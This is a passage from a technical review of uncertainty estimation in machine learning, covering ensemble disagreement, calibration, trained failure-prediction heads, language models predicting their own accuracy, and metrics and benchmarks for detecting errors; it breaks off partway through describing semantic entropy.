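The ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. To prove this, we split each member's error, f_m − y, into its deviation from the ensemble's average prediction, f_m − f̄, and the ensemble's error, f̄ − y. When we square the sum of these two parts and average over the members, the cross term disappears because the deviations add up to zero.

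Suppose two networks estimate the distance to the car ahead as 8 and 12 metres. Their average is 10 and their variance is 4. The ensemble's squared error is the average of the members' squared errors minus this variance. If the true distance is 10 metres, each member has a squared error of 4, so the ensemble's is 4 − 4 = 0. If the true distance is 15 metres, the members' squared errors are 49 and 9, which average 29, so the ensemble's is 29 − 4 = 25. The variance is 4 in both cases, but with a tolerance of 2 metres, the ensemble succeeds in the first and fails in the second.

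The identity subtracts the spread, so among ensembles whose members are equally inaccurate, the one with the largest spread has the most accurate average. The spread measures how much averaging helps compared with picking a member at random. A large spread on a particular input isn't necessarily a good sign, because the members' own errors may be larger there too. Abe and colleagues use the same result for classifiers, with the Brier score in place of squared error.

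An ensemble's spread would match its squared error on average if the true value behaved like another draw from the distribution of its members' predictions. For example, with very many members and a variance of 4 among their predictions, the expected squared error would be 4 for the ensemble and 8 for a single member. The expected squared difference between two members' predictions would also be 8. This condition is the numerical counterpart of calibrated votes, and we can't tell from the predictions alone whether it holds.

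Training choices can also reduce disagreement. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that, for several common training methods, the expected squared difference between the predictions of two independently trained regression models goes to zero as a setting such as the number of gradient boosting rounds increases. This does not remove any randomness in the outcome, so the models can agree almost perfectly and still make errors.

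For this reason, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have each network predict a variance as well as a value. The ensemble's total variance is the average of these predicted variances plus the spread of the predicted values. If both networks in the example predict a variance of 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5. In a test on 20 points from a noisy curve, they found that the spread alone was a worse measure of uncertainty.

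### Does averaging make an ensemble underconfident?

Disagreement isn't the ensemble's own failure probability, so an operator might instead use one minus the averaged top-class confidence. This has the right form, but averaging affects its calibration.

The five networks from the opening example have top-class confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.70, where the fifth network's top class is "dog". These average 0.80, but the ensemble's own top-class confidence is only 0.72. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed its members' mean confidence, and it is lower whenever members favour different labels. Averaging also usually raises accuracy. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member will have confidence below its accuracy.

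Wu and Gales (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* and support it with tests on CIFAR-100. The ensemble needed recalibrating even when its members were well calibrated, and poorly calibrated members did little harm. They recommend correcting the ensemble's averaged prediction instead of each member's prediction.

Single networks are often overconfident, and when they are, lowering their confidence improves calibration. This helps explain the good reputation of deep ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg describe them as the de facto standard, based on several independent benchmarks, but note that the ensembles' advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated.

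Averaging networks' predictions can even make calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that this could happen when the networks were trained with little data and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks less confident. Correcting the probabilities after averaging halved the expected calibration error on a range of tasks, compared with standard deep ensembles.

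The same effect occurs with numerical predictions. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) proves that averaging pushes an ensemble towards underconfidence, and Krogh and Vedelsby's identity gives the size of this effect. Averaging lowers the squared error by the spread and raises the predicted variance by the same amount. Suppose the members' squared errors and predicted variances both average 10, and the spread is 4. The ensemble then has a squared error of 6 and a predicted variance of 14.

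Whether this helps depends on how well calibrated the members already were, which can change with the data. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) tested models that predict forces and energies between atoms. With a smaller dataset, the deep ensemble's calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.20, while one Bayesian network's stayed at about 0.05.

### An ensemble or one larger network

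Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble's disagreement adds anything that a single, larger network lacks. They trained ten kinds of five-member ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and compared how much the members disagreed on familiar and unfamiliar test images. They disagreed more on unfamiliar images, as earlier work had found. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. The extra disagreement came with extra uncertainty in the individual networks, so it was not separate evidence that an image was unfamiliar.

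Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of a different design. Both models had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set for the same classes. Both also improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the first set and 0.76 on the second. Abe and colleagues infer that disagreement among the ensemble's members on an image indicates how much a larger network would help on that image.

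Single networks that do better on familiar images also do better under distribution shift, by a fairly predictable amount. Ensembles followed the same trend in accuracy and Brier score, and their calibration under shift was no better than that of single networks with similar calibration on familiar images. The same was true of ensembles that mixed different network designs.

Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, partly because training a single network to perform as well isn't always easy. Their results cover large neural networks, and they don't assume that ensembles of weaker models, such as random forests, behave the same way. For neural networks, they warn that relying on disagreement to measure uncertainty is dangerous without correct answers to check it against.

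## What does a head trained to predict failure learn?

To train a failure head, a developer runs the base model on labelled cases, marks each prediction as right or wrong, and trains a second model to predict the mark. This training uses the correct answer for each case, which neither MC dropout nor an ensemble uses to set its spread. Under the right conditions, the head's output is the probability of failure given its input features. Many published heads are trained on a different target, so their outputs mean something else.

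### Why right-or-wrong labels lead to a probability

Take all the cases that look the same to the head, and suppose that the base model fails on a fraction π of them. The head has to give them all the same output h. If the target is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the average squared loss is

π(1 − h)² + (1 − π)h² = (h − π)² + π(1 − π).

Only the first term depends on h, and it is smallest when h = π. The average log loss, −π log h − (1 − π) log(1 − h), is also smallest at h = π. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) uses both losses as the standard examples of proper losses, meaning that predicting the true probability minimises their average.

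Other losses do not train the head to output π. With absolute error, the best output is 0 whenever π is below one half, so the head would output 0 even for a 40% risk. The focal loss shrinks the log loss on easy cases to focus training on hard ones. At a common setting, its ideal output for a 10% failure rate is about 31%. A ranking loss depends only on the order of the scores. Even with log loss, counting each failure nine times to make up for its rarity raises the ideal output for a 10% failure rate to 50%.

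The features determine the reference class. In the earlier example, a head whose features don't distinguish night from day should learn to predict a failure probability of 0.05 for all 800 easy photos. A head with features that do distinguish them should predict 0.20 for the night photos and 0.029 for the rest. Both heads are calibrated, but the second is more informative.

### Conditions on the training

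The labelled cases used to train the head must be new to the base model. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones. A head trained on right-or-wrong labels for the training images would predict a failure rate of about 4%, when the actual rate on new images is 34%. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) also warn in *DEUP* that errors on training data generally lead to estimates that are too low.

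The head also needs enough capacity to represent how the failure rate varies. A logistic regression with a constant term, fitted by log loss without a weight penalty, has an average prediction equal to the overall failure rate on its training data. Its predictions can still be too low for one group and too high for another if no weighted sum of its features separates the groups properly. A very flexible head can instead memorise which training cases failed.

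The base model must stay the same after the head is trained. If the developer retrains the base model on cases it used to get wrong, many of those errors disappear, but the head still predicts them. New cases must also come from the same distribution as the head's training data, or the failure rate for a given set of features may change.

### When the base model makes few errors

An accurate base model gives the head few failures to learn from. Corbière and colleagues' classifiers were right more than 97% of the time on MNIST's handwritten digits. If a tenth of the 60,000 training images were held out to train the head, a classifier that accurate would get fewer than 180 of them wrong. If the head divided those errors evenly among 20 kinds of image, it would have fewer than nine for each kind, and each estimated failure rate would have a standard error of at least about a third of its value.

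*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) reports that holding out a tenth of the data to train the head usually made it worse at finding errors. With the simplest MNIST network, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-scored cases are mostly real errors, fell from 60% to 38%. The researchers therefore trained the head on the classifier's own training images. This can be sensible for ranking, since those images still show which kinds of case are harder, but they don't show how often new cases fail.

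Developers can also create more errors by making the training images harder. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, cropped, flipped and partly masked the images because, without any misclassified examples, their network had begun to give low confidence to images that should have been easy. Harder images produce more failures, but the failure rate on them differs from the rate on ordinary images.

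*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) adds an estimate of how uncertain the detector itself is. Its method, RED, learns a correction to the base model's top-class confidence. RED predicts the difference between a target, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and that confidence.

Suppose the classifier labels a set of similar photos with a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 80% of them. Scoring a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the score minus the confidence is +0.10 for the correct photos and −0.90 for the wrong ones, which averages −0.10. Adding this average to the confidence gives 0.80, the actual share of correct predictions.

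RED makes the correction with a Gaussian process, which also gives a variance. The variance is small when both the input and the classifier's output resemble training cases, and large otherwise. A corrected confidence of 0.80 implies a 20% chance of failure whether its standard deviation is 0.02 or 0.2. The larger value means that more labelled cases could change the estimate considerably. In tests on 125 small datasets, the variance was usually better than top-class confidence at detecting random inputs and inputs designed to fool the classifier.

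For a case far from the training data, the correction shrinks to zero and RED returns the original confidence. Qiu and Miikkulainen take this to mean that adding RED to a classifier carries almost no risk. That is reasonable for ranking, but the original confidence may be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The digit classifier that gave random noise a confidence of 91% would keep roughly that score, and the operator could detect the problem only from the variance. RED also trains partly on the classifier's own training data, which contains too few errors. Its corrected score can also fall outside the range 0 to 1.

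RED can't learn from a classifier that has made no errors. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest reserving some data that include at least one error. A single error lets the training run, but it isn't nearly enough to estimate a probability. Even after 1,000 held-out cases without an error, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### What a head can add to the base model's confidence

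One minus a classifier's top-class confidence is already an estimate of its probability of failure. If that estimate is right on average for every group of cases the head can recognise, the head can do no better than reproduce it.

Gollakota and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-class models and proper losses. Suppose the model gives the first label a probability p, and the true probability is p*. Under squared loss, the model expects a loss of p(1 − p). The actual expected loss differs from this by

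(p* − p)(1 − 2p).

If the model predicts a probability of 0.7 and the true probability is 0.6, the expected squared loss based on its prediction is 0.21. The actual average loss is 0.25, and the formula gives the difference of 0.04. A head can therefore improve on the model's own estimate of its loss only by finding cases where p is wrong on average, which are failures of multicalibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) relates the same result to right-or-wrong loss.

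What a head can learn depends on its inputs. A head given only the base model's probabilities can correct ordinary miscalibration. A head given the base model's input or internal features can also identify groups for which the probabilities are wrong. It may also have information that the base model never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere but also has its patients' medical histories.

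If a head that uses a classifier's own internal features predicts losses much better than the classifier does, the same features could improve the classifier's probabilities. Gollakota and colleagues say that the head should have little advantage over a well-trained classifier. In their experiments, the advantage grew with the classifier's multicalibration error and was larger for groups with worse calibration. They suggest training a head to audit the base model.

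### Predicting the probability of the true class

Corbière and colleagues trained a head called ConfidNet to predict the probability that a classifier gave to the true class, rather than whether the classifier was right. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the target is 0.9 if the photo shows a cat and 0.1 if it shows a dog. They used squared loss, first training the head with the classifier's feature layers frozen, then training it together with a separate copy of those layers.

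For a labelled case, the probability the model gives the true class partly determines whether its prediction is correct. If that probability is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so the prediction is correct. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong, because the probabilities sum to one and some other class must have at least 1/K. Between those thresholds, the prediction can be right or wrong. With ten classes, a true-class probability of 0.3 could be the highest, or another class could have 0.4.

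These guarantees don't carry over to ConfidNet's output, because ConfidNet has to estimate the probability without knowing the true class. Suppose that, among photos that look the same to the head, 60% show cats and 40% show dogs, and the classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 for all of them. Squared loss leads the head to the average target:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

The classifier labels all of these photos "cat", so it is right 60% of the time. The output of 0.54 is above 1/2, yet 40% of the predictions are wrong.

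The 0.54 is the probability that the classifier would label one of these photos correctly if it picked its label at random, choosing "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%. In general, ConfidNet's ideal output is the chance that a classifier would be right if it drew its answer at random from its own predictive distribution. For a calibrated classifier, one minus this output is the Gini impurity, and even a perfect ConfidNet would understate how often the top answer is right, unless the classifier is certain or gives its possible answers equal probabilities.

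The two targets are close when the classifier's probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, very few right and wrong predictions overlapped in true-class probability, and Corbière and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason.

They also tried right-or-wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve was 48.0% with those labels and log loss, against 49.9% with the true-class probability as the target. They argue that a graded target carries more information about each case, which helps when errors are rare. The graded target gives a slightly better ranking, but an operator can't read its output directly as a chance of error, as they could with right-or-wrong labels.

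### Hints, expected losses and closeness scores

DeVries and Taylor's network learns its confidence by paying for hints. Alongside its class probabilities, it outputs a number c between 0 and 1. During training, the probability p that it gives to the true class becomes cp + (1 − c). At c = 1 it gets no help, and at c = 0 it gets the full answer. The training loss is

−log(cp + 1 − c) − λ log c,

where the second term is the price of the hint and λ sets how high the price is. For a fixed p, the loss is smallest at c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), or at c = 1 if that formula gives more than 1. The confidence therefore depends on the price as well as on the network's prospects of being right.

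Training adjusts λ to keep the average of −log c near a budget the engineer chooses. A budget of 0.3 keeps the geometric mean of the confidence c near 0.74, whatever the error rate. When DeVries and Taylor added noise to a simple dataset and kept the budget fixed, the lowest confidence values rose, even though noise makes errors more common. They used the score mainly to detect unfamiliar images, which only requires the score to rank images usefully.

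Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) trains an error predictor on the base model's losses on held-out cases. Lahlou and colleagues wanted a measure that would catch mistakes shared by every member of an ensemble, which the spread of the members' predictions can't detect. Because the error predictor is trained with squared loss, it learns the base model's expected loss. This is a failure probability if the base model's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but not if it is log loss or squared error.

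The table below gives the ideal outputs for the photos above, which the classifier mislabels 40% of the time. The hint-buying rows assume that hints are always available and that the class probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3.

| What the head trains on | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| Whether the label is wrong | 0.40 |
| Probability given to the true class | 0.54 |
| Squared loss of the probability for "cat" | 0.25 |
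| Log loss, in natural units | 0.70 |
| Buying hints, λ = 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Buying hints, λ = 0.5 | 0.67 |

DEUP then subtracts an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty to leave the part of the loss that a better model could avoid. The expected zero-one loss for these photos is 0.40. No classifier with the same information could do better than "cat", so the aleatoric part is also 0.40 and DEUP's final score is zero. Zero is a sensible score for deciding where to collect training data, but an operator who took it for the chance of error would trust labels that are wrong 40% of the time.

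Lahlou and colleagues also deal with a base model that changes as new data arrive. They record its error on each new case before adding that case to the training set. The error predictor receives the input along with information about the current training set, such as how much data lies near that input. In their tests, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

For numerical predictions, a head can be trained to predict how close the model's output is to the true value. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) predict the nitrogen oxide emissions of gas turbines. They train a confidence head to predict exp(−e/5), where e is the absolute error in emissions units. This target is 1 for an exact prediction, 0.37 for an error of 5 units and 0.14 for an error of 10.

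This head is trained with log loss on a graded target, so it learns to predict the average of that target. Its output is described as the likelihood of a low error, but the average is not the probability that the error stays within any particular tolerance. Suppose one turbine's predictions are always off by 3.5 units, while another's are exact half the time and very wrong the other half. Both should get a confidence of about 0.50. With a tolerance of 5 units, however, the first turbine's predictions never fail, while the second's fail half the time.

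A separate model produces the system's final trust score, from 0 to 100, by predicting the absolute error from the confidence, two measures of ensemble uncertainty and the distance from the training data. A trust score of 90 therefore reflects a low expected error, not a 90% chance of being within tolerance. On labelled data, the confidence head ranked predictions usefully, with a mean absolute error of 0.202 overall and 0.070 for the most confident tenth. But the labels come from a single turbine, and nobody can check the scores on the other 56 turbines without measuring their emissions.

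### Language models that predict their own accuracy

A language model can be trained to predict its own failures. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained models to predict the probability that they know the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. The models did this well, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though their probabilities were poorly calibrated there. The predicted probabilities rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint.

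In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a head learns when it is trained to predict failure. They used ten fairly small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions, with four or ten options, on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, so that a wrong answer would mostly reflect missing knowledge.

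For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option and called this its accuracy. ConfidNet's target is the same quantity. This probability is the chance that the model's answer is right if the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, but not if it always gives its most probable answer.

They then used squared loss to train an adjusted copy of each model, with a linear probe on its final layer, to predict this accuracy before each question was answered. The original model, unchanged, still supplied the answers. They held out whole topics for testing. For example, a model trained on subjects such as biology and law was tested on computer science, history and philosophy.

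Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. The correlation between these percentages and accuracy on the test topics was 0.04. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset.

Part of that gain may come from the change of format. Yax and colleagues gave even the chat models plain text without chat formatting, and compared a stated percentage with a trained probe. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), two models stated their confidence along with their answers, and this separated right answers from wrong ones well without any such training, though on only 100 trivia questions.

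Yax and colleagues next asked whether the probe tracked accuracy or something that usually goes with it. They compared it with output consistency, which is one minus the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all options are equally likely and 1 means the model always gives the same answer. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

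On the medical test questions, one model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The probe gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong answer. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions. On arithmetic, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

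The researchers then tested every trained model on every dataset. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the models. A positive value means confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
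| Academic subjects or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

Unlike the other tests, the arithmetic test has questions that closely resemble the training questions. It consists of easy multiplications, and the training set includes easy additions and harder multiplications. Across 38,581 individual questions, confidence was also closer to accuracy when the training data contained similar questions, and closer to consistency when it didn't.

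The two signals also developed at different times. Confidence began to track consistency early in training. Later, on academic subjects and medicine, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the test topics. Yax and colleagues compare confidence at this later stage to the judgment of an outside observer who has watched the model answer certain questions and learned which ones it gets wrong.

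The probe might simply have been reading the answer probabilities, which the model computes from the same final layer. To check, they retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy barely better than it tracked consistency. Confidence did still track consistency, so the probe can detect consistency without the final layer. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* also supports this, reporting that fine-tuning makes a model's stated confidence draw on its internal uncertainty about its answer.

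This is what squared loss should produce when the head can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If consistency is the only useful feature on a new topic, the best output is the average accuracy at that level of consistency. That average normally stays above random guessing, because the options a model favours are right more often than the others. But it includes both questions the model gets confidently right and questions it gets confidently wrong, so the score can be a sound probability for the whole group without separating the two.

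Confident errors of this kind can make up a large share of a model's mistakes. When Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each question, all three agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight. These numbers are small, but a head that tracked only consistency would have given all six errors a low probability of failure.

Yax and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions without written reasoning and measured similarity between questions with a single text-embedding model. They report mainly correlations, which don't establish calibration, because halving every confidence score would leave a correlation of 0.73 unchanged. To read the trained score as a probability, an operator still has to compare it with how often the model answers correctly on the topics where it will be used.

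## How well do uncertainty scores find errors in tests?

Researchers usually test an uncertainty score by sorting a model's predictions from least to most uncertain and checking where the errors fall, which measures how well the score ranks predictions, not whether it is calibrated. In image classification, MC dropout, ensembles and ConfidNet have not consistently beaten the top-class confidence of a single network. Results for language models vary more. Uncertainty scores find errors fairly well on clear factual questions, less well on ambiguous questions and in code from small models, and hardly at all early in a long research task.

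### The risk-coverage curve

An operator can accept the predictions whose uncertainty is below a threshold and send the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The area under this curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

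The earlier classifier mislabels 5% of 800 easy photos and 30% of 200 hard ones. If its score leads the operator to accept all the easy photos before any hard ones, the selective risk is 5% at any coverage up to 80%, then climbs to 10% as the operator accepts the hard photos. The AURC is 0.055. A constant score would have an AURC of 0.10, the overall error rate, because rejecting photos at random doesn't change the error rate among the rest.

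The AURC also depends on how accurate the base model is. Suppose a second classifier has half the error rate in each group, 2.5% and 15%. Its AURC is also half as large, at 0.028, although its AUROC is slightly worse (0.71 instead of 0.72). Even with a constant score, the second classifier would have an AURC of 0.05, which is better than the first classifier's AURC with an informative score.

The choice of metric matters for MC dropout and ensembles because both can change the model's predictions as well as its uncertainty scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends AURC, which accounts for both, because an operator wants fewer undetected errors, whether the classifier makes fewer errors or the score detects more of them. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* uses AUROC instead, so that a gain in accuracy isn't mistaken for a better uncertainty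 score.

Some researchers subtract the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's error rate, which a score reaches by ranking every error last. They intended this "excess AURC" to measure ranking alone, but several studies cited in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found that it still depended on accuracy. It also does in the example, where the lowest possible AURC is 0.005 for the first classifier and 0.001 for the second. The excess therefore falls from 0.050 to 0.026, although the ranking doesn't improve.

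Traub and colleagues also object that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very low uncertainty. Selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of accepted predictions, so one error among the first few accepted makes it very high. In a large test set, an error 1% of the way down the ranking adds 6.6 times as much to the AURC as an error halfway down.

Their alternative divides by all predictions, including the rejected ones. The area under the resulting curve, which they call AUGRC, is

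AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2,

where a is the base model's accuracy. The two classifiers in the example get 0.030 and 0.015. The more accurate classifier still does better, but the formula shows how much accuracy and ranking each contribute. If two scores share a base model, AUGRC puts them in the same order as AUROC. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the order of the scores on five of them.

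### Tests on image classifiers

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compared scores from several research fields on the same image collections. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a convolutional network on test images that resemble its training images.

| Images | Top-class confidence | MC dropout, averaged confidence | MC dropout, mutual information | ConfidNet |
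|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 143 |
| ImageNet photos in broad classes | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 | 8.30 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 | 5.32 |
| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 | 4.81 |

The researchers concluded that no method from the literature beat top-class confidence across a realistic range of failures. They counted MC dropout's averaged confidence as a version of that baseline, and it beat plain confidence on all six collections. Mutual information did worse than averaged confidence on all six. ConfidNet, the failure head that predicts the probability of the true class, beat plain confidence on three collections and did worse on the other three. On the wildlife photos, its AURC was more than twice that of plain confidence.

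MC dropout led partly because averaging the dropout passes made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the averaged dropout confidence, so it was better at picking out its own classifier's errors. But the gain in accuracy was enough to give MC dropout the lower AURC.

The ranking of methods can also reverse under distribution shift. With a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network, MC dropout had a slightly lower AURC than plain confidence on the ordinary tissue slides (0.05 against 0.09). On slides from a hospital not in the training data, its AURC was 304, against 62.5 for plain confidence.

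Even rounding can change the result. A very confident network gives many photos a top-class probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, so those photos can no longer be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of top-class confidence was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits. A new score could therefore appear to beat top-class confidence only because it avoids this rounding.

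The researchers measured calibration separately, after rescaling the scores that don't run from 0 to 1. Several other scores were about as well calibrated as top-class confidence.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* tested only ranking. It compared nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photos of retinas. The researchers used the same network for different scores wherever possible, and trained it with dropout even when the score didn't need it. None of the scores consistently beat top-class confidence, and the result was the same with two other network designs.

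Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.1% on abdominal CT images, for example, and from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells. But the ensembles' uncertainty scores were not consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Top-class confidence had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset in these tests, well above chance. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of correct predictions, it missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

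### Scores that improve on plain confidence

If a classifier labels one photo correctly and another incorrectly with the same top-class confidence, that score can't show which label is wrong. The network's internal features may still differ between the two photos, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses those features to look for confident errors.

If the classifier labels a photo "cat", the method compares the photo's features with those of training photos that the classifier correctly labelled "cat". It first removes the 512 directions in which features vary most, because these mostly repeat information already reflected in the classifier's confidence in its top class. It then measures the distance to the hundredth-nearest of those training photos and combines this distance with that confidence.

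Shin and Kim ran 385 tests under distribution shift, using five ImageNet classifiers. The combined score matched or beat top-class confidence on excess AURC in 382 of them. Each comparison used one fixed classifier, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the result. The largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002.

The gains were small when top-class confidence already ranked errors well. In two versions of the same vision transformer, AUROC rose by 0.08 percentage points for the one with better confidence scores and by 0.42 for the other. The largest gains were on natural shifts, such as unusual photos and drawings of familiar objects.

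This test measured ranking. Before combining the two signals, the method turns each into a percentile among correctly labelled validation photos. A distance value of 0.1 means that only 10% of those photos were further from their neighbours, not that the label has a 10% chance of being right.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied models that recognise actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. On four datasets, top-class confidence had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.89, and entropy was about as good. Energy, a score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, did worse on three of them. On the largest, its AUROC was 0.80, against 0.87 for top-class confidence.

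Liu and colleagues found that the combined model was often less confident than its video or motion part alone, and that this happened much more often when its answer was wrong. They trained models with a penalty for this drop in confidence and with artificial failures made by swapping features between video and motion. This training improved AUROC by at most 1.6% and AURC by at most 9.6% over the best earlier methods. It also made the models more accurate, which alone lowers AURC.

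In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tested both ranking and calibration on a classifier that labels sentences in several languages as simple or complex. Rejecting the 10% most uncertain predictions raised the macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally, from 0.81 to 0.85. They favour MC dropout, particularly for new languages and types of text. But plain top-class confidence did well on nearly all their measures, and averaging it over dropout passes gave a clear advantage on only one.

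Khallaf and Sharoff tested the calibration of the dropout spread by rescaling it and subtracting the result from one to get a "confidence". The calibration error therefore depends on how they rescaled the spread as well as on the spread itself.

### Finding errors in image segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example to outline a tumour on a scan. A few wrong pixels rarely matter, so researchers often define failure using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by the sum of their sizes. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the Dice score is 0.8.

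In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) tested scores that rate a whole scan. Their datasets covered the brain, heart, prostate, lungs and kidneys, and most test sets included shifts such as scans from new hospitals or scanner makers. They used AURC with one minus the Dice score as the risk, which depends on both how well the scores rank scans by risk and how good the segmentations are, but does not require the scores to be calibrated.

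The best score measured how much five networks disagreed when outlining the same tumour, using the average Dice score between the ten possible pairs of outlines. It consistently did better than averaging the uncertainty of the pixels or using a separate network that Zenk and colleagues trained to predict the Dice score directly.

Disagreement may do better here than in classification because it is measured with Dice scores, as failure is. Averaging pixel uncertainty is known to be biased by the length of a region's edge, where pixels are often uncertain even in a good outline. A large tumour can therefore look uncertain merely because it has a long edge. Pairwise Dice scores depend instead on how much of the region the networks disagree about. But if all five networks miss the same part of a tumour, their outlines can still agree perfectly.

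A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer errors among the predictions the operator keeps. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied connected regions in street scenes, such as a patch the model labels "car". A region counts as a failure if it overlaps no real region of the same class. In one system, a failure head called MetaSeg had an AUROC of 0.8420, against 0.8375 for a simpler head. But when each head kept 90% of the regions in every image, 24.7% of MetaSeg's were failures, against 24.5% of the simpler head's.

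The two results are compatible because AUROC compares regions across all images and thresholds, while the second test compares regions within each image at one threshold. The difference in kept failures is also small. Across three systems and four sets of regions, Kang and colleagues did not establish that MetaSeg kept fewer failures than the simpler head.

MetaSeg kept fewer failures than a ranking by entropy in all twelve comparisons. That entropy came from the simpler head's failure probability, and it is low when that probability is near either 0 or 1. A region with a 95% chance of failing has the same entropy, 0.29 bits, as one with a 5% chance. An operator who keeps low-entropy regions would keep both and reject a region with a 30% chance of failing. Ranking by failure probability is therefore better for choosing which regions to keep.

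### Semantic entropy

A language model can give the same answer in many different words, so the probability of one particular sentence may be low even when the model is sure of its content. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
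2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

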